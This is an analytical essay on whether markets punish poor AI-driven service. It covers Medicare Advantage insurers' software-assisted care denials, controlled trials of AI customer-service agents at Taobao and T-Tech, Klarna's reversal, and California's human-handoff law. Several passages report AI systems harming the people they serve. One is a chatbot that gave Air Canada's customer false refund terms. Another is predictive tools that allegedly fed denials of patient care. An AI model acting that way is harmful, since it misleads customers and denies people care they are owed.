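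Some facts fit the idea that markets reward insurers for denying care. The three largest insurers had 32% of Medicare Advantage members in 2008, while the three largest in 2023 had 58%. According to MedCity News (2026), in June 2024 CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for the other insurers in the inspector general's data. CVS had the highest denial rate for skilled nursing in 2019, and after that it grew by about 12% a year, while Medicare Advantage as a whole grew by about 8%.

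These figures can't establish that denials caused the growth. Large insurers may deny more because they can afford specialized reviewers, and they may have grown because of their brands. Highmark and Molina also had very high denial rates for some post-acute care but far fewer members.

Overall denial rates are also misleading because insurers require authorization for different services. KFF reports both the denial rate and the number of requests per member. Multiplying them gives the number of denials per member, which is more useful.

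| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but the two insurers issued about the same number of denials per member. When an insurer stops requiring authorization for routine services, its denial rate rises even if it denies no more requests, because routine requests are usually approved. UnitedHealth did drop some requirements in 2023 and 2024. Denials per member are still an imperfect measure, because refusing a month in a facility matters more than refusing a scan.

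There is better evidence that denials are profitable, at least before counting any members they drive away. CVS calculated that it saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities. In 2022 it put aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23% across insurers. For-profit plans denied more of these requests than nonprofit ones, according to the Medicare Rights Center, as one would expect if money influences the decisions.

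An insurer can use the savings from wrongly denied claims to attract customers with dental care or gym memberships, which are easy to compare when choosing a plan. But the government was projected to spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than they would have cost in traditional Medicare, or more than $2,000 per member. These extra payments could fund most of the benefits, so an insurer might grow just as fast without wrongly denying any claims.

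### Members who leave when they get sick

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Advantage enrollees more likely to leave after new complex diagnosis* (2026) describes a study of over a million members, led by Mark Meiselbach of Johns Hopkins University. Developing a serious condition such as heart failure or Alzheimer's disease raised the chance of leaving Medicare Advantage or switching plans by 3.3 percentage points. The increase was 1.4 points for people with one new condition and 12.8 points for the small group with four or more.

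The study did not measure denials, so it can't show how members react to them. If only a tenth of the newly ill members had a request denied, and all the additional departures came from that tenth, a third of that group would have left because of the denial. If denials caused none of the additional departures, the share would be zero. Survey evidence suggests that access to care affects whether members stay. Becker's *4 reasons why members leave a Medicare Advantage plan* reports that members who had trouble getting the care they needed were 1.33 times as likely to leave their plan.

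An insurer that paid every valid claim would attract few of the members who leave rivals that treated them badly. Becker's reports in *Medicare Advantage disenrollment jumps with each complex diagnosis* that, of the 3.3 points, 2.8 were people moving to traditional Medicare and only 0.5 were people choosing another private plan.

The insurer may not mind losing these members either. Suppose the government pays it $15,000 a year for a sick member whose care costs $18,000. If she leaves, the insurer saves $3,000. Medicare pays more for sicker members to prevent this, and if the payment is high enough, the insurer will want to keep her. But where the payment falls short, the insurer saves money when bad service drives her away. A bad reputation can push the insurer to improve only if healthy members leave too, and most of them have never needed it to approve expensive care.

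Many sick Medicare Advantage members can't easily leave their plans. Traditional Medicare can leave patients with large bills, so many people buy supplemental insurance called Medigap. In most states, Medigap insurers can reject people who did not buy it when they first joined Medicare. Kwon, Jazowski and colleagues (2025), in *Medigap Protection and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees With Cancer*, studied 180,057 members with a new cancer diagnosis. Members in states that guarantee access to Medigap switched to traditional Medicare at more than double the rate of members elsewhere, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Some dissatisfied members therefore stay in their plans because they can't get Medigap.

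Quality ratings don't seem to help members avoid this. In Meiselbach's study, newly ill people left four- and five-star plans about as often as three-star plans. Among all members, far fewer leave five-star contracts, according to Becker's *Nearly half of Medicare Advantage beneficiaries disenroll from their plans*. The ratings may therefore be a good guide only for members who stay healthy.

Competition also weakens when insurers use the same contractor, because a member who changes insurers to avoid that contractor may find that the new insurer uses it too. In June 2024, naviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's data. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, though this gap may partly reflect which patients and insurers it served.

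Hospitals may be better placed than patients to punish insurers, because they see hundreds of decisions and can compare companies. In a 2024 survey cited in the Senate report, 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan the year before. Those systems mostly complained of denials and late payment. Healthy members can see when a hospital leaves an insurer's network, so its departure can make otherwise hidden low quality affect the insurer's sales. But hospitals also have reason to object even to correct denials, because they want to free beds and get paid.

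### Injury claims and traditional Medicare

Automated claims handling is much older than nH Predict. Since the 1990s, car insurers have used a program called Colossus to value injuries. A claims adjuster enters the injuries and treatments, and the program recommends a settlement range. Each insurer tunes the program to its own past settlements, so leaving out expensive cases would lower the recommendations. Allstate, one of the best-known users of Colossus, agreed in 2010 to pay states $10 million and change how it managed the software. The agreement did not establish that Allstate had systematically underpaid claimants.

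Many of these claims come from people injured by the insurer's customers. These people did not choose the insurer and can't leave it, so even perfect information about its settlements would give them no power as buyers. They depend on courts and regulators instead. A driver choosing car insurance might prefer a company that pays strangers little, if this lowers the premium.

The US government is testing automated reviews in traditional Medicare. Its WISeR program began in six states on January 1, 2026, and requires prior authorization for services it considers vulnerable to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Private contractors use AI to help review the requests and receive a share of the savings. Their income therefore depends on savings, which are easy to measure, while a wrong denial may never be discovered. The program requires a licensed clinician to make the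 final decision to deny a request.

Earlier experience suggests that reviews can save money without reducing quality. Prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and the government expanded it nationwide after finding that it met the program's requirements on quality. Traditional Medicare's denials also seem less likely to be overturned on appeal. In 2022, patients in traditional Medicare won 28.7% of appeals, compared with more than 80% in Medicare Advantage, although the services were very different.

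WISeR also separates the effect of incentives from that of market selection, because patients don't choose the contractor. If wrong denials became common, competition for customers could not be the cause. The government decides which contractors to keep, and could judge them by the money they save or by audits of their denials.

### Lawsuits and laws

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed the breach of contract claims to continue because UnitedHealth's coverage documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and the court may never decide whether nH Predict's projections were accurate.

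In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could help resolve some of the open questions. They include its policies on skilled nursing since 2017, the goals and expected benefits of nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The staff records could show whether the 1% target affected pay. UnitedHealth does not have to provide the tool's source code, data or medical guidelines. The court later extended the deadline to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*).

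By August 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking compensation for a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for insurance because of UnitedHealth's alleged misconduct (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). This could cover people who never made a claim but paid for a better service than they would have received. UnitedHealth wanted to defend itself using the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar lawsuit, and patients have sued Cigna over PxDx.

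Several states have responded by requiring human review. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually since July 2026. These laws mostly do not protect Medicare Advantage members, because federal rules override them. The federal Medicare agency said in 2024 that insurers may use AI to help predict the length of a stay but must base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances.

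Such rules would stop software from issuing denials by itself, which the insurers say it doesn't do. They would do less about a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case, or a care coordinator whose manager expects a patient's stay to match the software's projection. Checking whether a person really made the decision requires records of how long reviews take, how often staff depart from the software's recommendation, and how doing so affects their evaluations. The Senate report recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive software and that regulators audit insurers whose denials rise sharply.

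Regulators still lack much of the data for this. The Medicare agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect denial figures by plan and type of service, and it expects to require all Medicare Advantage insurers to report them starting in 2027. KFF expects the data to take several years to become available.

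## AI customer service

AI support leaves no public record comparable to insurance appeals, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which companies gave a system to randomly chosen workers or customers and let researchers compare the results. These experiments can show whether service got worse at one company, but few followed customers long enough to see whether they left.

### The Taobao experiment

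The most informative comparison between an AI system and human staff comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. About 38,000 remote workers answer customers there when a simple chatbot has failed to help. In May 2024 Alibaba developed a system, built on a large language model, that could conduct some of these chats by asking what had gone wrong and proposing a solution from the company's standard procedures. It could take only routine issues, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. A worker supervised each chat the system handled and could take it over. Monitoring software also called in the worker if the customer seemed frustrated or raised a problem the system couldn't handle.

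*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from August 15 to 31, 2024. 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system on routine chats and handled the rest themselves, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats.

| Effect of introducing the system | Chats the AI could take | Chats only people could take | All chats |
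|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Customers who returned with the same issue within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

Ratings fell sharply for the chats that the AI system could take but rose slightly for the other 94%, so average quality across all chats did not measurably change.

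The human chats probably improved because workers gave them more attention. Taobao's workers handle about three chats at a time, and those with the AI system switched away from their other customers less often. Their pay may also have encouraged this, because they earned a quality bonus on the chats that only people could take, while the routine chats paid by volume alone. This is another example of the multitask problem, in which workers shift their effort to the tasks where quality is rewarded. The pay rule seems to have covered both groups of workers, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but only one group could leave the routine chats to an AI system.

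If the effects per chat stayed the same, the average rating would start to fall once the AI system handled more than about 18% of chats. But the benefit to other customers might grow as the system freed workers from more routine chats, which would raise that threshold.

Wang and colleagues treat repeat contacts as essentially unchanged, which is slightly too favorable to the AI. For the chats the AI could take, their estimate is compatible with an increase of about 5 percentage points. When they analyzed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

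Alibaba gave the system to all its workers on September 1, the day after the trial ended. A repeat contact counts if it comes within seven days of a chat, and that period had not yet passed for chats from the trial's last week. The company therefore can't have had complete figures on repeat contacts when it expanded the system. The expansion is also an example of how a routine can reach a huge number of customers without any firm gaining market share.

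### Chats the AI finished alone

Workers took over from the AI system in 65% of the chats it started. To see how much this helped, Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats with one that a worker without the system had handled from start to finish. Both chats in a pair concerned the same kind of problem and began with customer messages of similar tone and urgency.

| How the AI chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Returned within seven days | Rating |
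|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| Software called in a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

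Wang and colleagues report that the chats the AI finished alone were 64.6% shorter. They took that figure directly from a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large reductions and understates large increases. The table gives the values converted to ordinary percentages. The same conversion changes the overall reduction from 16.8% to 15.5%.

The chats in the first row account for more than half of the total fall in ratings, though a dashboard that tracked containment would count them as successes. The matching probably makes these chats look better than they were, because the AI system tended to finish the easier cases, while the matched human chats included some that turned out to be hard.

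The matching has the opposite bias for frustrated customers. It compares AI chats that had already gone badly with human chats that only began the same way, many of which presumably went well. Some customers in the AI chats would have become just as angry with a person, so the AI system probably did less damage than estimated.

Timing also seems to matter. The frustrated customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the AI system before a worker took over, compared with about three when the software detected a problem too hard for it. Workers then sent frustrated customers fewer messages and offered them less help. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to learned helplessness, in which workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer.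 A company that promises human backup can therefore still provide bad service if the backup arrives late.

### Which measure is quality

Chat duration, like handle time, is clearly a proxy for service quality. Ratings come from customers themselves, but only 17% of chats received one, and customers give them when the chat ends, often before they know whether a promised refund will arrive. Customers may also give a low rating to a chat that solved their problem because they dislike talking to software. When the AI finished chats alone, ratings fell but customers did not return more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's manner was worse than its solutions.

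That conclusion assumes that repeat contacts are a good measure of unsolved problems. Suppose human workers leave 50 of every 100 customers without a solution, and 43 of those 50 contact the company again. An AI system might leave 60 without a solution but discourage more of them from trying again, so that the number who do is still 43. The repeat contact rate would be 43%, Taobao's actual average, in both cases, even though the AI system left ten more customers without a solution.

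Repeat contacts and ratings are both indirect measures of quality, but a conflict between them is informative. A company that looked only at repeat contacts would conclude that its AI system was faster and just as good. If it also looked at ratings, it would know that something was wrong, but to identify the problem it would still need order records showing whether the refund or replacement arrived.

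The ratings also suggest that customers noticed the worse service immediately. To that extent, Taobao's support is an experience good, and the drop in quality was hidden mainly from people who had not yet needed help.

### AI that drafts replies for people

A few months earlier, Alibaba had tested an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The human agent could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 Taobao agents with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, received the assistant in January and February 2024.

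Agents with access to the suggestions identified the problem 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their average rating rose by 0.042 points, and the share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days did not change. These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that ratings would rise by 0.184 points if an agent went from never using the suggestions to always using them.

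In both Alibaba experiments, ratings changed but repeat contacts mostly did not. Ni and colleagues offer a good reason. The assistant could improve the conversation, but it did not change the company's rules about what an agent may offer a customer, such as a refund or an exchange.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment with 138 customer service agents. Suggested replies from AI made the agents more empathetic and 22% faster, but customers who were complaining again about the same problem were hardly any happier. Many of those complaints came from recurring faults, such as late deliveries, that a pleasant conversation can't fix even if it raises the rating.

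*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI assistance, found gains in speed and no average loss of quality. It followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support to small businesses, as their employer introduced a chat assistant in 2020 and 2021. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 82%, and customer satisfaction fell by 0.12 points, from 80, but neither change was statistically significant.

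Only a small pilot of the rollout was randomized, but managers scheduled training mainly to avoid disrupting service, and the results held up under several other methods. The gains went mostly to beginners and weaker agents, whose output rose by about a third. The best agents gained almost no speed, and their resolution rate and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate answer instead of writing a better one.

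Ni and colleagues found the same pattern at Taobao, where access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. The top agents' customers also returned slightly more often. The rating figures may exaggerate the difference between the groups. If the insignificant effect on the second-best fifth is counted as zero, the five groups' effects average about 0.16, almost four times the overall effect of 0.042. Some agents probably had an unusually good or bad month before the trial and then drifted back towards normal.

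An AI assistant that improves the average support agent can make the best ones slightly worse. A company that hired excellent staff to provide careful support would have less reason to adopt it than a company with high turnover and many beginners.

### A newer system

All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and AI models have improved a lot since. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a recent system at T-Tech that answers questions about a referral program, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to either this AI agent or its existing scripted bot, with about 17,600 conversations in each group.

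| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer returned within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 (difference not significant) |

In this case, the containment rate rose while errors and repeat contacts fell, so a higher containment rate does not necessarily mean worse service. The AI agent also cut the time staff spent per customer by 30%.

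The improvement in repeat contacts shrank from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five. Some of the AI agent's customers may have waited longer before finding out that their bonus still had not arrived. A company that tracked repeat contacts for only 48 hours would have overstated the benefit.

T-Tech had also compared several versions of the agent in an earlier trial. Two of them had similar containment rates, closing 82.2% and 84.4% of conversations without a human. But expert reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's conversations and 0.9% of the second's. The containment rates barely reflected this difference. T-Tech found it because it had paid experts to review 800 conversations per version and had set a 5% limit on critical errors.

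The developers rewarded the agent mainly for making claims that its sources supported. On a set of difficult past conversations, this training reduced the share of its written answers with unsupported claims or other violations from 68.6% to 8.6%. But it also reduced the share of its responses that addressed what the customer needed, from 89.0% to 71.5%.

The old bot was a low standard for comparison, and the trial can't show whether T-Tech's customers would have been better off with people. Human operators could see customer records that the agent couldn't, and they could act for customers, while the agent could only look up information. When the researchers checked human operators' past replies against the agent's sources, they could fully verify only about three quarters of the factual claims. A better model would not close that gap unless the company also gave it more access. *Boundaries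 of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial registered for March to October 2026, compares an AI agent directly with human workers, although hired students play the customers.

### Companies that changed their minds

The Swedish payments company Klarna became the standard example of a company that replaced support staff with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its support chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents so that customers could always reach a person.

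Klarna took 15 months to say this publicly, and the measures it had published did not show the problem. Either those measures missed a decline, or the decline came later. Siemiatkowski did not say that customers had left, but he described access to a person as important for the brand, so the fear of losing customers may have been enough. He was also preparing Klarna for a stock market listing, which gave him a reason to sound reassuring.

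Tuck School of Business says that Klarna scaled down its AI system and brought people back. The company's later figures support the claim that it brought people back, but not that it scaled down the AI system. In November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before. The company seems to have added people for customers who wanted them while giving the AI system more work. Its number of active customers also kept growing and passed 100 million in 2025. Klarna was signing up new stores at the time, so this growth does not show that customers were content with the support, but the company did not visibly suffer in the market either.

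Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized and let the employees keep their jobs, saying its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors.

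The bank had made a mistake by its own standards, since it still needed staff to answer the calls. Managers could see the overtime within weeks, and a union could point it out. Customers who quietly put up with a worse answer leave no such evidence, which may be why Klarna took so much longer.

Cases like these are a poor guide to how often companies regret using AI. Journalists report a reversal because it is surprising, and a company that saves money by giving customers slightly worse answers has no reason to announce it.

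### Whether customers leave

Surveys suggest that companies could lose customers by using AI. In December 2023 the research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers and found that 64% would rather companies did not use AI in customer service, and 53% would consider switching to a competitor if they learned that a company was going to use it.

Customers who say they would consider switching may not do so, because changing banks or broadband companies takes time and sometimes money. The survey question was also about AI in general, so the answers don't separate customers whom an AI system had failed from those who disliked the idea. Gartner, like the software vendors that publish similar surveys, sells to companies that are worried about customer service. Figures on cancellations would be far more convincing.

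One experiment, reported in Fang, Yuan and Zhang's *When AI Decides*, tracked later purchases by nearly one million customers of a large online retailer. Some of them could get a partial refund from an AI system without returning the product, and these customers bought more later. The retailer paid out more in refunds but saved on processing and made more profit overall, even though some customers showed signs of exploiting the system.

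This result is good evidence that customers can reward a company for better service, at least when they notice it themselves. A refund without a trip to the post office is easy for customers to notice, but it also gives them money, so the result does not show that they would spend less after a slightly worse support chat. An equivalent experiment on AI support would follow Taobao's customers for a year and compare how much they bought.

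Even that would cover only one company, and evidence of market selection has to compare many. Published satisfaction scores for whole companies can't provide this evidence, because a broadband customer's overall satisfaction also depends on price and connection speed. The existing experiments support the claim that AI can lower service quality in a way that some company measures miss, but they provide almost no evidence that companies grow because of it.

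Employment data show that companies are adopting AI customer service but reveal little about its quality. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Employment should fall if AI systems now solve problems that people used to solve, which would not harm customers, but it would also fall if customers had given up calling.

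### Air Canada and the cost of a wrong answer

Courts can protect customers when no competitor offers better service. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. According to another page of the airline's website, customers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after traveling, but Air Canada refused.

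In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its website chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but if they followed its reasoning, a company would find it hard to blame its software.

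Moffatt received only C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference in fares plus interest and fees. An airline that refused every customer in this position would save C$650.88 on each one and pay C$812.02 to each one who sued and won. Apart from legal costs and bad publicity, refusing would save money unless more than 80% of the customers sued and won.

Moffatt also discovered the error only because it was in the customer's favor and the airline refused to honor it. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no reduced fare existed, Moffatt would probably have paid the full price and never complained. When a chatbot makes both kinds of error, customers will sue mainly over the ones in their favor. A company that corrects the errors customers complain about could end up with a chatbot that is wrong mostly in the company's favor, even if nobody intends it.

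### The right to reach a person

California's AB 1609 regulates customers' access to human agents. It became law on September 28, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* explains that the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their websites must let customers ask for a human agent during business hours. When a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day. It must also tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

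Fines can reach $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That is a much stronger deterrent than Moffatt's award. If a company saves $6 each time it keeps a customer from reaching its staff, ignoring requests would lose money even if the state imposed the maximum fine for only one violation in 800. How often the state will fine companies is unknown, and "good-faith effort" leaves them room to argue.

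A coalition of businesses opposed the bill, arguing in a letter from CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, that fixed time limits would make agents rush, especially in complex cases, and lead to incomplete or wrong answers. The businesses had an obvious interest in avoiding the cost of more staff, but the objection is sound in principle. Waiting time is easy to measure, and a company could meet the limit with agents who have no time to solve customers' problems. The final law is less rigid than the early versions, which would have limited time on hold to five minutes, and it lets companies offer an appointment instead of a hurried conversation.

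The results from Taobao suggest that the law will help some customers more than others. Human agents were good at rescuing chats when the AI system reached its limits early, but bad at it when the customer was already angry. An average Taobao chat lasts less than eight minutes, so a customer who argues with a chatbot and then waits another 15 minutes may reach a person too late for the conversation to go well, though they might still get a refund.

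The law also helps only customers who ask for a human operator. T-Tech's customers did so in about 12% of conversations, both with the scripted bot and with the more accurate AI agent. A customer who gets a confident but wrong answer about a warranty has no reason to ask for a human.

PYMNTS reports that the software vendors Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a human agent into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Like other per-resolution pricing, Zendesk's pricing still gives the vendor a reason to keep customers with the AI system for as long as the law allows.

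## Whether AI makes quality cheaper to check

Most protections for buyers depend on someone checking how good the work was, and the cost of doing so is the verification cost. If an AI system answers a support chat for a few cents but a person still has to phone the customer to learn whether the connection works, most firms won't phone. However, AI may also make checking cheaper, because it can read transcripts, contracts and claim files.

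### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of doing work will fall much faster than the cost of checking it. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. If K stands for computing power and reusable knowledge, automating task i costs

cost to automate = i / K

A person can check the result at a cost of

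cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time before the outcome becomes known, and S is the checker's experience. A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and can afford to check it if checking costs less than a budget B. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
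| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can be negative even when many tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where machines can do a task cheaply but people can't afford to check it. Suppose machines can do 40% of tasks cheaply, people can afford to check 50%, and whether a task is in one group is unrelated to whether it is in the other. The gap is then −10 percentage points, but 20% of tasks are in the risk zone. If K doubles, machines can do 80% of tasks cheaply and the risk zone grows to 40%, even though checking costs no more than before.

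The cost in this formula depends heavily on the time t. A dead connection shows up within a day, while it may take three months to learn whether a patient whom the insurer sent home early can walk again. With the same wage and experience, the formula makes checking the patient's recovery cost about 90 times as much as checking the connection. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating the checker as responsible until the outcome is known. But a doctor who gives a second opinion on a claim needs the same hour to read the file however long the outcome takes, so the formula overstates the cost of that kind of check.

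People may also get worse at checking. In the model, experience settles at

S = (T + P) / d

where T is time spent on routine work, P is time spent on deliberate practice such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. This result assumes a fixed wage. Catalini and colleagues also consider a case in which experts' wages rise faster than their speed. Experienced checkers then cost more per check than beginners, so the formula would imply that losing experience makes checking cheaper.

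### Why a firm may skip the check

Let L be the amount of work a firm gives to AI, v the share that it verifies, and τ the degree to which the AI does what people intend. The harmful output that nobody catches is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L

The firm chooses its checking budget to minimize

cost of checking + ℓX

where ℓ is the amount the firm itself pays for each unit of harm.

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 100,000 claims, staff check half of them, and 10% of the unchecked decisions are wrong. If each of those 5,000 wrong decisions costs a policyholder $100, the total harm is $500,000. Checking the other 50,000 claims at $4 each would prevent that harm for $200,000. But an insurer that bears a fifth of the harm would save only $100,000 by checking, so it won't. It would have to bear at least 40% of the harm to recover the cost of checking.

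Liability increases ℓ, and Catalini and colleagues expect it to change what firms sell. A firm that can check its AI system's work cheaply could insure customers against bad results and compete on that guarantee.

For competition between firms, the cost of checking matters more than whether it falls as fast as the cost of doing the work. In the two-firm broadband example, suppose the careful firm's whole extra cost of 2 per unit comes from checking. If AI halves that cost, a firm that skips the checks saves only 1 per unit, and the reputation premium also halves, however cheap it becomes to answer customers. Careful firms can therefore benefit from AI even if the cost of checking falls more slowly than the cost of answering.

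### Whether checking needs human time

The prediction that checking will lag behind depends on the claim that checking takes human time, which is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once software can perform it, as with an automated test of a computer program, and count only work that still needs people as verification. No improvement in automated checking could therefore refute the claim. It is more useful to ask how much checking still needs people.

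AI may make it much cheaper to check quality in customer service. Suppose a support department handles 10,000 chats a month, 50 of which contain a wrong answer about a warranty. Supervisors read a random 2% of chats at a cost of $5 each. Those 200 chats contain one wrong answer on average, and none in more than a third of months. Suppose software then reads every chat, catching 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flagging 5% of the other chats. It flags about 540 chats, 45 of which contain wrong answers. Supervisors can read the flagged chats for about $2,700, or $60 per error found, compared with $1,000 per error under random sampling.

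Software that reads transcripts still can't verify whether a customer's router works. Its score is also a new proxy for quality, and the company decides what earns a high score. Above all, the company owns the results. Cheap scoring helps a company that serves customers badly by mistake, but a company that profits from unsolved cases can score every chat without disclosing the results.

AI tools that help patients write appeals let the person harmed by a denial check it. Suppose a free tool raised appeals from 18 to 50 per 100 skilled nursing denials in Medicare Advantage, and half of the additional appeals succeeded. Patients would win 16 more cases, which would reduce the insurer's savings from denials by about a fifth. Those patients would benefit greatly, but the insurer would keep most of its incentive to deny care.

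A tool that helps patients appeal insurance denials should be judged by how many patients win who would otherwise have lost or not appealed. A trial could measure this by offering the tool to a random half of patients with denials. An advertised success rate of 80% would not be good evidence that the tool works, because about 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed anyway.

### Shopping agents and how sellers respond

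AI agents could also compare sellers before a customer buys. An agent with many users could pool their experiences, which would shorten the detection lag. If an insurer wrongly refuses claims from 2 of every 100 policyholders a year, each policyholder will wait 50 years on average to have a claim wrongly refused. An agent that serves 100,000 of them could see 2,000 wrong refusals in the first year, if it can recognize them. Its developer would also need a reason to publish the record, and a developer that earns commissions from insurers may not have one.

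Research so far has mostly studied simpler agents. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. Half of the renters received an assistant. The daily rate was about $70. Renters could also owe a refueling charge, as well as an add-on fee of up to $12 unless they canceled it online in time.

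Across 30 simulated markets, assistants that could cancel the add-on themselves saved their users $13.70 per day when sellers could not react, and $8.70 after sellers adapted. Sellers recovered about half of their lost fee revenue by raising the daily rate. Renters without assistants paid about $0.40 more, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

The simulated renters, however, opened the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field studies find that 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a software license. Huang and Xiao conclude that assistants help mainly by acting for renters, but real people might gain more than the simulated renters did from having the contract read for them. Sellers could also make assistants less effective by accepting cancellations only by phone. Under that rule, renters with assistants canceled in time at most 13% of the time, compared with 97% normally.

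*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that accurate advice can leave some buyers worse off. In the model, an online store carries two of three products, and customers without AI compare only those two. An AI assistant can search all three and shows each customer the two that are truly best for them. Customers then give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, in price or quality.

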